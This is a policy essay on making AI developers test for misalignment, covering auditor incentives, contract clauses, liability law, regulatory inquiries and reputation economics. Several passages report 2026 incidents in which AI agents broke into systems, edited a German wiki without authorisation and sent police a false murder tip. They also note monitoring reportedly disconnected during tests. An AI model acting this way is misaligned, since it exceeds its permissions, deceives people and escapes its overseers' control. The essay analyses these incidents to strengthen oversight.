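A trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the terms of an auditor's job can matter. Factories there had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. As safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But the factories chose and paid them. A factory paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the readings.

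*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 factories. The researchers left about half the factories under the old system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, giving the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

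Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit, and many of these readings were just below it. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest auditors. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

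Duflo and colleagues made all the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the numbers if there were no repeat readings, and could still attract customers by being known as lenient if auditors weren't assigned at random.

A second firm could do the same for AI certificates by rerunning 20 percent of the certifier's tests and rereading a sample of its transcripts. Nobody can measure misalignment directly the way an engineer can remeasure a factory's smoke, so these checks would mainly show whether the certifier did the work it described. Planted flaws could show whether the work was good enough. Random assignment would also be harder because there are few competent AI auditors and few developers to assign them to.

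Most current plans leave out the central payment and random assignment. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under the leading American proposals, developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let developers pay their evaluators if the fee doesn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Brundage and colleagues also want this condition, but concede that it isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work from the same client. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body that would accredit and fund evaluators, which is closer to the Gujarat model.

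California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or take a job where a financial interest would likely impair their objectivity. These rules cover only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and neither law requires an audit. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, as Tam notes in *United States*. Gujarat's old system also had mandatory audits and rules for auditors, so buyers shouldn't assume that such requirements are enough.

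A low price can be a warning, as it was in Gujarat. If a certificate supposedly took five people three months but cost $20,000, the certifier probably didn't do all the work.

### A buyer's checklist

Before relying on a certificate, a buyer can ask the developer or the certifier:

- What did the certifier examine? The certificate should cover the search for misalignment, and not only data security or office procedures. If the product runs on another company's model, the buyer needs evidence about that company's search too.
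- When did the checks take place, and when does the certificate expire? For AIUC-1, Zeltser suggests asking for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.
- Which version of the model did the certifier check, and with which instructions, filters and tools? These should match what the buyer will use.
- What access did the certifier have, and what did the developer refuse to show? Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.
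- Who chose the certifier, who paid, and how much? The buyer should also ask whether the certifier sells the developer anything else, and whether anyone rechecks its work.
- What voids the certificate, and who has to tell the buyer? AIUC lists changes that should lead to a reassessment, including a new model version, further training, different safety settings, new tools or permissions, and a serious incident. If none of these would affect the certificate, it may describe a product that the developer no longer sells.

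## Putting diligence into contracts and liability

A buyer that relies on a misleading certificate may have no claim against the developer. A contract can create one by requiring the developer to promise something about the model or the search for flaws, and to pay if the promise is false. The wording of the promise determines who bears the loss from a flaw that nobody had found by the time of the sale.

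### What the seller promises

| Promise | If the developer ran the agreed tests and they missed the flaw | If the developer never tested | What the buyer has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model is not misaligned" (flat warranty) | The developer pays | The developer pays | That the model is misaligned |
| "We know of no misalignment" (knowledge statement) | The buyer bears the loss | The buyer bears the loss | That the developer knew |
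| "We ran the tests in Schedule A and know of no misalignment" (inquiry statement) | The buyer bears the loss | The developer pays | That the developer skipped tests, or knew |

A flat warranty works like strict liability, under which the developer in the worked example tests even though nobody is watching. It also costs a careful developer less. If the developer owes 500 for each misaligned model it sells, the warranty costs an average of 10 per model with the strong test and 50 without it. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2006) makes a similar point about firms that already know how safe their products are. When such firms bear substantial liability, a safer product can cost less to supply overall, even if it costs more to make.

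However, software companies usually cap their liability, often at about a year's fees. A cap equal to the price would remove the developer's reason to test, because selling a misaligned model and refunding the buyer would cost no more than withholding the model. In the worked example, the cap would have to be at least 219 to preserve that reason, more than twice the roughly 94 that buyers would then pay for the model.

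A flat warranty can also lead to disputes about what counts as misalignment. Anthropic changed its mind about whether its break-ins counted, and a customer suing over a similar incident might have to prove in court that it did.

Developers will sign a knowledge statement more readily, but a developer that never tested its models can sign one truthfully. If a contract counted only what the chief executive knew, OpenAI might also have been able to sign one while some of its employees already knew about the German wiki episode. Lawyers who draft contracts for the sale of companies deal with this by naming the people whose knowledge counts and requiring them to make reasonable inquiries before signing.

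An inquiry statement leaves the buyer with the risk that a proper search missed something. In the worked example, that is a 2.2 percent chance of losing 500, or an expected loss of about 11 per model sold. The buyer can allow for this in the price, and the developer is responsible only for work it controls.

### A sample clause

The numbers and time limits in this invented clause are only examples, and a lawyer would need to adapt it.

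> 1. Before delivery, the Developer ran the 3,000 tests in Schedule A on the version of the Model that the Buyer will use. Its staff read 600 of the transcripts, picked at random. After asking everyone named in Schedule B, the Developer knows of no case, other than those listed in Schedule C, in which the Model went outside the limits in that schedule.
> 2. The Developer will keep all the transcripts for three years. Within 10 business days of a request, it will give the Buyer any 50 that the Buyer picks from the numbered list.
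> 3. Once a year, and after any change to the Model, the Buyer or a third party may rerun 200 of the tests, picked at random.
> 4. If the Developer learns of another such case, or of a mistake in its testing or review, it will tell the Buyer within 10 business days, even if it is still investigating.
> 5. If the Developer did not do the work in paragraph 1, it will pay the Buyer the sum in Schedule D, even if the Model has caused no harm. A report under paragraph 4 is not in itself a breach.

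The clause refers to limits on what the model may do, so nobody has to prove what caused its behaviour. The duty to report mistakes would cover a case like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapons filters.

The last sentence of paragraph 5 matters because a developer that had to pay for every problem it reported would have a reason to stop looking for problems after the sale. The buyer can still make a claim if the developer knew about the problem when it signed.

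### How large the penalty has to be

The developer in the worked example makes 17.1 more by skipping the strong test. Suppose the buyer inspects with probability *q* and collects a penalty *F* if it finds that the developer skipped the test. Skipping then costs the developer *q* × *F* on average, so the penalty deters it only if *q* × *F* is at least 17.1. A penalty of 17.1 is enough if the buyer always inspects, but if the buyer inspects 10 percent of the time, the penalty must be about 171, nearly twice the price of the model.

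Inspectors also make mistakes. If they recognise a skipped test 90 percent of the time and wrongly accuse a careful developer 5 percent of the time, the penalty has to rise to about 202. The penalty should also apply to a developer that runs the weak test instead of the strong one, since the substitution earns it 15.2 more.

A buyer may not be able to collect that much. American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed payment far above a reasonable estimate of the loss. A buyer that paid 89.1 for an untested model worth 50 has overpaid by 39.1. If a court would enforce only that amount, the buyer would have to inspect about 44 percent of the time. That is realistic only if each inspection takes little work, as when the buyer just asks for 50 transcripts. Fines set by law can be larger than a buyer's loss, so an official can inspect less often.

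### Paying the developer to test

*Motivating a supplier to test product quality* (Yehezkel, 2013) studies how a buyer can get a supplier to test a product when the buyer sees neither the test nor its result. The buyer, which might be a government considering a new defence system, learns the product's true quality only by using it. Under the best contract, the buyer pays well if the quality turns out to be the kind that a good test result predicts. Otherwise the buyer pays little, and the supplier may even have to pay the buyer. Refunding the developer's testing costs would not help a buyer that cannot see the testing, because the developer could take the money and skip the work.

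In the worked example, suppose that the buyer pays 14 for each aligned model and charges the developer 126 for each misaligned one, and that testing is the developer's only cost. Out of 100 models, a developer that runs the strong test sells 90 aligned ones for 1,260, pays 252 for the 2 misaligned ones it missed, and spends 1,000 on tests, for a profit of 8. A developer that skips the test also receives 1,260 but owes all of it for 10 misaligned models. With testing, the buyer pays a net average of about 10 per model tested, roughly the cost of the test.

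This works only if the developer can afford the 126. If it can't, the buyer has to reward it for withholding bad models instead. The buyer would have to pay at least 125 for every failure the developer reports, and about 139 for every good model so that the developer doesn't fail everything, even though an aligned model is worth only 100 to the buyer. Yehezkel finds that a buyer may choose a less efficient supplier because that supplier can afford such terms. In AI, this would favour large companies over small ones.

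The buyer also has to find out which models were misaligned. If it detects only half of them, the charge has to rise to about 264. A buyer that collects money for misaligned models also has a reason to claim that a good one is misaligned. In Yehezkel's model, the contract addresses this by tying the quantity the buyer purchases to the quality it reports, so that the buyer loses by understating quality. An AI contract could similarly let a buyer collect only if it provides transcripts of the misbehaviour and stops using the model.

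### How securities law judges an investigation

In lawsuits over new shares and bonds, American courts have judged for decades how thoroughly underwriters investigated. Underwriters are banks that buy these securities from a company and resell them to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement, which the company files before the sale, is wrong or incomplete on an important point. The company is liable however careful it was, but an underwriter has a due diligence defence if it investigated reasonably and then had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. It does not have to investigate parts that an expert such as an auditor has certified, but it must have had no reasonable grounds to doubt them.

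*Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968) shows that asking good questions is not enough. BarChris, which built bowling alleys, sold bonds in 1961 and went bankrupt the next year. The underwriters' lawyers had asked its officers sensible questions and received answers that would have been reassuring if true. But the lawyers did not check the answers against the company's major contracts, or insist on seeing minutes that nobody had written up yet. The court held that underwriters must make a reasonable attempt to verify what a company tells them. By that standard, a buyer who sends a questionnaire would also have to check the answers.

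The WorldCom case concerned how far underwriters can rely on experts. WorldCom, a telecommunications company, sold about $17 billion of bonds in 2000 and 2001, then collapsed in an accounting fraud. Its underwriters argued that they had relied on the auditor's work. In 2004 a federal judge, Denise Cote, refused to clear them without a trial. The auditor had reviewed the most recent figures but not audited them, and a review did not count as certifying them. Even for the audited figures, a jury could find warning signs, such as line costs that were suspiciously low compared with those of WorldCom's rivals. J.P. Morgan, one of the lead underwriters, settled for $2 billion the following year.

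A legislature could treat AI the same way. The developer would be liable for false statements about its testing, and a cloud company that resells the model would be liable too unless it had investigated. The reseller could rely on a process certificate until it had reason to doubt the certificate. Courts can compare a bank's investigation with what other banks usually do, but AI testing has few settled customs to use for comparison. Courts also judge with hindsight, when the missed problem looks obvious.

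The existing rule may soon apply to an AI developer. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. If the registration statement describes Anthropic's safety testing, the underwriters have a reason to check that description.

### When looking gets a company into trouble

Liability can also discourage developers from looking for problems. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that any duty to compensate victims gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose harm they may have caused. This is especially worrying for AI because most of the people who could find the problems work for the developers.

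Experiments with mock jurors support part of this concern. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service descriptions of a car company that had decided against a safety improvement. In some versions, the company had first compared the improvement's cost with the lives it would save. This analysis did not protect the company from punitive damages and may have increased them. Companies that put a higher value on a life fared worse, even though using a higher value leads a company to pay for more safety. Viscusi suggests that jurors started from the company's figure and awarded more to send a message.

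The participants did not deliberate as a real jury would, and they read about a company that had measured a danger and left it in place. The results are therefore weak evidence about how jurors would treat a developer that finds misalignment and fixes it or withholds the model. They are more relevant to the many developers that release models with known minor flaws, since a plaintiff could use a system card or risk report to show that the developer knew of the flaws.

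One remedy is to keep test records out of court, but this could also keep them from buyers. The US Environmental Protection Agency instead offers lower penalties in exchange for disclosure. A company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. If it found the violation some other way, it usually gets only 75 percent off that part. A similar rule for AI would reward developers for searching systematically as well as for reporting what they find.

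Ramakrishnan proposes increasing developers' liability for failing to investigate. A developer that lost a lawsuit would owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired competent independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not having hired such evaluators. Ramakrishnan doubts that even these changes would fully offset developers' reasons not to investigate, and wants a legal duty to do so, with outsiders checking that developers comply.

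### Flaws that nobody could have found

Under negligence law, a developer is not at fault for missing a flaw that no reasonable test would have revealed. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, concludes that negligence law cannot deal with behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent, and prefers strict liability. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that negligence law can still apply because releasing a model despite a substantial risk of unpredictable harm can itself be careless.

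Ramakrishnan also proposes letting a jury infer negligence without further proof if a model clearly malfunctions, for example by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful, which would make good test records valuable to it. Negligence suits already make testing effort public. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges in its suit that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week.

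Another argument for negligence is that it can motivate more care than strict liability when a developer could cause more harm than it can pay for. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm. Basic safety measures cost $10 million and leave a 1 percent risk of that harm, while advanced ones cost $50 million and leave a 0.5 percent risk. Under strict liability, the developer can lose only its $5 billion. Moving from basic to advanced measures would cost another $40 million but cut its expected liability by only $25 million, so it stays with the basic ones. If a court would clear it for taking advanced measures, moving to them would eliminate its entire $50 million expected liability, so it takes them.

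Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence liability would also encourage the comprehensive measures. A court might well require them, since they are easily worth their cost to society. But the developer would have to spend another $190 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million, so it would do better to stay negligent.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after December 9, 2026. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. The developer has a defence if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product was not enough for anyone to discover the defect. This depends on the most advanced knowledge anyone could have obtained, so a developer that merely hadn't thought of a feasible test would probably lose, even if it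 had searched hard. EU countries can remove the defence in some circumstances.

Under the directive, courts can order a company to hand over evidence, and will presume its product was defective if it refuses. But only individuals can claim, and damage to property used solely for work is excluded. A patient injured by a hospital's AI could claim, but a bank whose AI damages its own systems would still depend on its contract. The EU had also planned separate rules on liability for AI, but The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans* reports that it shelved them.

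### The American and European inquiries

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. It has long required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so a company can break the rules by claiming that a product is safe without having checked. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency opened an inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30. On October 14 the agency demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and safeguards. It also wanted marketing materials, which it could compare with the companies' records (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).

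On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (Infobae, 2026) reports that, as of early November, the agency had taken no formal action against either company and had given no date for the testimony. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had said in September that logs showed the systems following instructions instead of acting on their own, but Anthropic's own investigation had found misalignment.

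*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR. The agency may only want information that METR has, and an inquiry is not an accusation. But other outside evaluators may hesitate to help investigate incidents if doing so brings legal costs.

The European Commission has asked about diligence more directly, sending safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, says in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the questions covered how the companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models already on the market. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, the Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluation should work. Courts and buyers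 could use that guidance as a standard for judging a developer's testing.

On November 6 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, the companies replied on November 24.

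Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on December 4, reports that the European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Because the break-ins happened during tests, the companies may argue that the AI Act's exemption for research applies. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. A Commission spokesman told The New Indian Express that the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's market.

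The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. If a developer saved 0.1 percent of its sales by skimping on tests, the maximum fine would deter it if the chance of paying it was at least 1 in 30. The AI Office, which enforces these rules, has about 125 staff.

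## Building and reading a reputation for looking hard

Courts and regulators will examine only a few developers' testing. But most developers sell one model after another, and if buyers catch a developer skipping tests, it may have to sell its later models for less. Whether this threat makes developers test depends on how much a good reputation is worth and how likely buyers are to find out about skipped tests.

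### When future profit deters cheating

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) studies sellers who promise high quality when no court will enforce the promise. Buyers can't see the quality before they buy, but they discover it afterwards, tell each other, and never trust a cheat again. A seller who cheats saves money once but loses the extra profit on all later sales, so sellers keep their promises only if that later profit, discounted to today, is worth more than the saving.

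This requires a price above the cost of making a good product. If competition pushes the price down to cost, a seller earns no future profit by staying honest, so it cheats. Buyers who understand this should be suspicious of a bargain. Klein and Leffler credit a similar idea to Adam Smith, who attributed goldsmiths' high wages to the precious metals that customers entrusted to them.

In the worked example, a developer that tests makes 72 per model if buyers trust it, while one they don't trust makes 50. The difference of 22 is the reputational rent, the extra profit per release that a developer earns because buyers believe it tests well. Competition could eliminate this rent. If rivals forced the price of a tested model down to about 65, a careful developer would make 50, the same as without a reputation. It could then make 15 more per model by skipping the test, with no reputational rent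 to lose.

Klein and Leffler add that a seller has more to lose if it has spent money on things that are worthless without its customers' trust, such as advertising its brand. Spending on data centres puts less at risk, because a disgraced AI developer could rent them to somebody else. Buyers also have to know who made the product. If a bank's AI agent misbehaves and the bank doesn't know whose model it runs on, the blame falls on the whole industry.

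The theory is hard to apply to testing mainly because Klein and Leffler assume that buyers always find out about cheating. In the worked example, 90 percent of untested models are aligned, so most buyers of an untested model never notice anything wrong.

### How often someone has to check

Suppose a developer values profit from its next release at 0.9 times profit from this one. This discount factor accounts for interest and the chance that there will be no next release. All future rents are then worth 22 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ...) = 22 × 9 = 198.

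Skipping the test brings in an extra 17.1 now. If someone inspects a share *q* of releases, always recognises a skipped test and tells every buyer, skipping costs the developer *q* × 198 on average. Testing pays if that cost is at least 17.1, which requires inspecting at least 8.7 percent of releases, or about one in eleven. The penalty is lost future sales, so no court has to enforce it.

Now suppose that nobody inspects, and buyers stop trusting a developer only when one of its models turns out to be misaligned. Assume that every misaligned model on sale is discovered before the next release. A developer sells a misaligned model 10 percent of the time if it skips the test and 2 percent of the time if it tests. Skipping therefore adds only 8 percentage points to the risk of losing buyers' trust, and 8 percent of 198 is 15.8, less than 17.1.

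The deterrent is even weaker because a careful developer will eventually lose its reputation through bad luck. It keeps its reputation after each release with a probability of 0.98, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the reputation is worth 22/(1 − 0.9 × 0.98), or 186, at the next release. That is worth 168 today, so the deterrent is 8 percent of 168, or 13.4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the deterrent is 24.2, which is enough to make the developer test. The developer starts testing at a discount factor of about 0.92.

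| Discount factor | Share of releases someone has to inspect | Expected loss from skipping if buyers punish only public failures | Do public failures alone deter skipping, which gains 17.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19.5% | 6.5 | No |
| 0.9 | 8.7% | 13.4 | No |
| 0.95 | 4.1% | 24.2 | Yes |
| 0.98 | 1.6% | 43.6 | Yes |

These results depend on how buyers learn and react. With a factor of 0.9, if buyers distrust a developer for only five releases after catching it, the loss falls from 198 to 81 and someone has to inspect 21 percent of releases. If instead the inspectors' findings come out five releases late, the share to inspect is about 15 percent. For public failures, even a factor of 0.95 is high enough only if at least 64 percent of misaligned models come to light before the next release. Anthropic's fourth break-in took about seven months to come to light.

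A developer that is running out of money may care much less about its next release. With a discount factor below about 0.44, it would skip the test even if someone inspected every release.

### When nobody knows how good the developer is

Unlike Klein and Leffler's sellers, who know exactly what they are selling, the manager in the economist Bengt Holmström's 1999 model of career concerns starts out not knowing his own ability, and neither does any employer. Each year's result is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see only the result, and base the next year's pay on the ability they infer from it.

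Working harder improves the result, so it makes the manager look more able. Employers expect this and subtract the effect of the effort they think the manager made. Their estimates of ability are right on average, but a manager who slacked off would look less able than they are, so managers keep working.

The incentive fades as employers learn. If luck varies as much as ability does, employers move their estimate halfway towards the first result, but only one eleventh of the way towards the tenth. Effort continues in the long run only if ability keeps changing, which makes old results less informative. In *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, Heinsalu (2018) corrects errors in Holmström's mathematics but finds that the results are qualitatively the same.

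Like the manager, a developer may not know how good it is at training aligned models or at finding flaws in them. Holmström's model suggests that a new developer has the most to gain from a good record, and that an established one may put in less effort. A big change in how developers train models should restore the incentive to work hard, because buyers can then learn less from a record built with the old methods.

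However, the manager puts effort into whatever employers can see. If buyers judge a developer by how few incidents become public, the developer can improve its record by making better models, but also by searching less for problems or staying quiet about the ones it finds.

*Experimenting with Career Concerns* (Halac and Kremer, 2016) studies a related problem, in which a manager who privately learns that a project is going badly may put off ending it because admitting failure would hurt their reputation. A banker, for example, may renew a bad loan. When managers learn from bad news, such as a default, the problem tends to be worse for projects that looked promising. An AI developer may likewise be slowest to withdraw its most admired model.

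### Good news and bad news

*Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009) argues that which firms have the strongest reason to invest in quality depends on the kind of news that reaches buyers. In its model, quality lasts for a while, so a firm's investment today affects what it sells later. Buyers see neither the investment nor the quality, but they learn from occasional events.

If the only events are breakthroughs that prove high quality, a firm with a poor reputation invests because it has the most to gain from one, while a firm that buyers already trust gains little and invests little. If the only events are breakdowns that prove low quality, the trusted firm invests because it has the most to lose. A firm with a poor reputation then stops investing, and because buyers expect this, its reputation does not recover. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite a study of eBay which found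 that sellers who received negative feedback became more likely to receive more of it, and more likely to leave.

Most news about misalignment is bad, so the theory gives some reason to expect that trusted developers will keep testing, and some reason to worry about developers whose reputations have already collapsed. Good news could help those developers rebuild their reputations. For example, a developer could publish its score in a blind trial with planted flaws.

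### Why more reports can mean better practice

A developer that looks harder for problems finds more of them and, if it is honest, also reports more. Buyers who judge developers by the number of problems they report will therefore penalise it for its diligence.

Hospitals have the same difficulty. In a 1996 study, Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units. She had expected the better-led units to make fewer errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. She attributed this to nurses in those units feeling safer admitting and discussing mistakes, so that more came to light.

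The United States encourages such admissions in aviation. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and removed the names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA cautions against using the number of reports to estimate how often something goes wrong.

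An AI developer that reports a problem has less protection than a nurse or pilot who does. A nurse's report goes to colleagues who can fix the problem, and a pilot's reaches the public without the pilot's name. A developer's report identifies the developer and goes directly to customers, lawmakers and competitors.

Buyers can offset this by being more lenient about flaws that a developer reports itself. Suppose outsiders would expose 25 percent of the flaws in a developer's released models, and the developer would find and report 80 percent if it kept searching. With the search, 85 percent of the flaws become public, because outsiders also find a quarter of the ones the developer missed. If buyers punish every flaw equally, the search more than triples the punishment.

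Even if searching were free, the developer would gain from it only if buyers punished a self-reported flaw less than a quarter as severely as one that outsiders found, because outsiders had a one-in-four chance of exposing the flaw anyway. Buyers therefore need to be most lenient about flaws that only the developer was likely to find. They shouldn't forgive everything, because a developer that lost nothing by reporting a flaw after release would have less reason to catch it before release.

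### How people received the disclosures of 2026

By Anthropic's account, it began reviewing its own files on July 23, found its first three break-ins the next day, notified those affected on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. Less than two weeks later, Democrats in the House of Representatives sent critical letters to Anthropic and OpenAI. Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents* reports that 22 lawmakers signed the letter to Anthropic and 29 signed the one to OpenAI. The lawmakers called the incidents "deeply troubling" and cited a Reuters report that monitoring systems had sometimes been disconnected during OpenAI's earlier tests. That report is more direct evidence about diligence than the break-ins are.

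Anthropic published another set of incidents on October 9, some involving government websites. In one, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes the police as calling "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The White House said that Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September, so most of the delay came before the company knew. Officials announced the same day that AI companies must notify affected parties of such incidents.

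The police had good reason to be angry, since a false tip can waste detectives' time no matter how long the developer has known about it. But nobody would have complained about the delay if Anthropic had never found the tip. If a developer expects the same anger for finding an incident late as for hiding it, it has less reason to search its old records.

Lawyers may add to this reluctance. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security firm ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that a victim's criminal complaint could lead to a prosecution, and that AI companies that use such incidents for marketing "are playing with fire".

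OpenAI's wiki incident became public after two outside researchers found the edits by searching the open web, Stan (2026) reports in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*. OpenAI already knew about them. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI contrasted the wiki incident with the Hugging Face attack, which it had treated as a security incident and disclosed the next day. OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question to discuss in publications such as system cards.

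That may be how OpenAI's staff saw it, but the explanation came only after the wiki case was exposed. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had made it public.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs drew a different lesson from the wiki. He told Infosecurity Magazine that "you can't disclose what you can't see" and that detection should come first. His advice is good for the industry, but it doesn't explain OpenAI's silence.

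Both companies received heavy criticism, so a developer watching them might not conclude that finding and reporting its own incidents is worthwhile. But most of the criticism came from lawmakers, police and commentators. Customers may have judged the two companies differently, and the reputational rent depends on what customers will pay.

### What departing staff have said

Staff can see how carefully a company tests, and in 2026 several resigned publicly. Of their accounts, David Robinson's is the most useful for judging diligence. His resignation essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length, says he oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches and led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework.

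Robinson wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. His criticism is more credible because Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, called the core of it "substantial and correct".

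Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, agreed with Robinson and said he regretted helping to spread the idea of "iterative deployment", which means releasing models step by step to learn from real use. He objected that it had given companies an excuse to be sloppy and to ship models with flaws they knew about. Roon, the OpenAI engineer, replied that iterative deployment had been a massive success.

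Robinson also said in an interview that alignment is a scientific problem, and that the companies have enough resources and are putting in enough effort but "don't know how" to solve it. A buyer can reasonably blame a developer for not hiring aviation safety experts, which it could do next month, but not for lacking a method that nobody has.

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September drew more attention. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reports that Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, said Coxon was "correct" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. These statements are strong evidence that some insiders are frightened, but a buyer can't learn from them which tests Anthropic skipped, if any.

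People who leave in protest are also unrepresentative of staff, because contented employees rarely publish essays about testing. Buyers can give more weight to checkable claims, such as Robinson's claim about who OpenAI hires.

### When lenders' reputations were at stake

Mortgage lenders before the 2008 financial crisis faced a similar temptation. They decided how carefully to check borrowers, then sold many of the loans to investors, a practice called securitisation. Its supporters argued that lenders would still check borrowers properly, partly to protect their reputations.

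*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) tests this in the American market, where investors were more willing to buy loans to borrowers with credit scores of at least 620. Borrowers who score 621 hardly differ from those who score 619, so their loans should default about equally often if lenders checked both groups equally carefully.

The data covered more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans that required little proof of income, investors ended up with more than twice as many from just above the cutoff as from just below it. The loans above the cutoff should have been slightly safer, but they were 10 to 25 percent more likely to default within two years. Since about 5 percent of loans defaulted, this is an increase of roughly half to one percentage point.

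Keys and colleagues attribute the difference to investors seeing the borrower's credit score but not whether the lender had asked how secure the borrower's job was. Loans with full proof of income showed a similar jump in sales at a score of 600, but no significant difference in defaults. The gap at 620 shrank when New Jersey and Georgia passed laws that made it harder for lenders to sell loans, and returned after the laws were relaxed.

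Bubb and Kaufman (2011) dispute this explanation in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*. They argue that lenders used the 620 cutoff because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, had told them to, and that lenders therefore checked borrowers below 620 more carefully whether or not they planned to sell the loan. Bubb and Kaufman find jumps in defaults at the cutoffs even where the share of loans sold does not jump, including among loans made in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had collapsed. In one set of estimates they cite, the default rate rises by 10 percentage points while the share sold rises by only 1.7, which is too small an increase to plausibly cause the rise in defaults.

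Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, defend the original finding for subprime loans with little proof of income. They argue that the ease of selling a loan includes how quickly it sells as well as whether it sells.

Both sides accept that lenders checked less carefully just above 620, but they disagree about whether selling the loans was the reason. The episode is therefore suggestive evidence that reputation failed, and the size of the effect is uncertain. If Keys and colleagues are right, the parallel with AI is close, because buyers of models also see published scores but not the work behind them. Reputation might be even less effective for AI, because a misaligned model may show no sign of misalignment for years, whereas a bad loan usually becomes apparent when the borrower stops paying.

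### Keeping a developer's record

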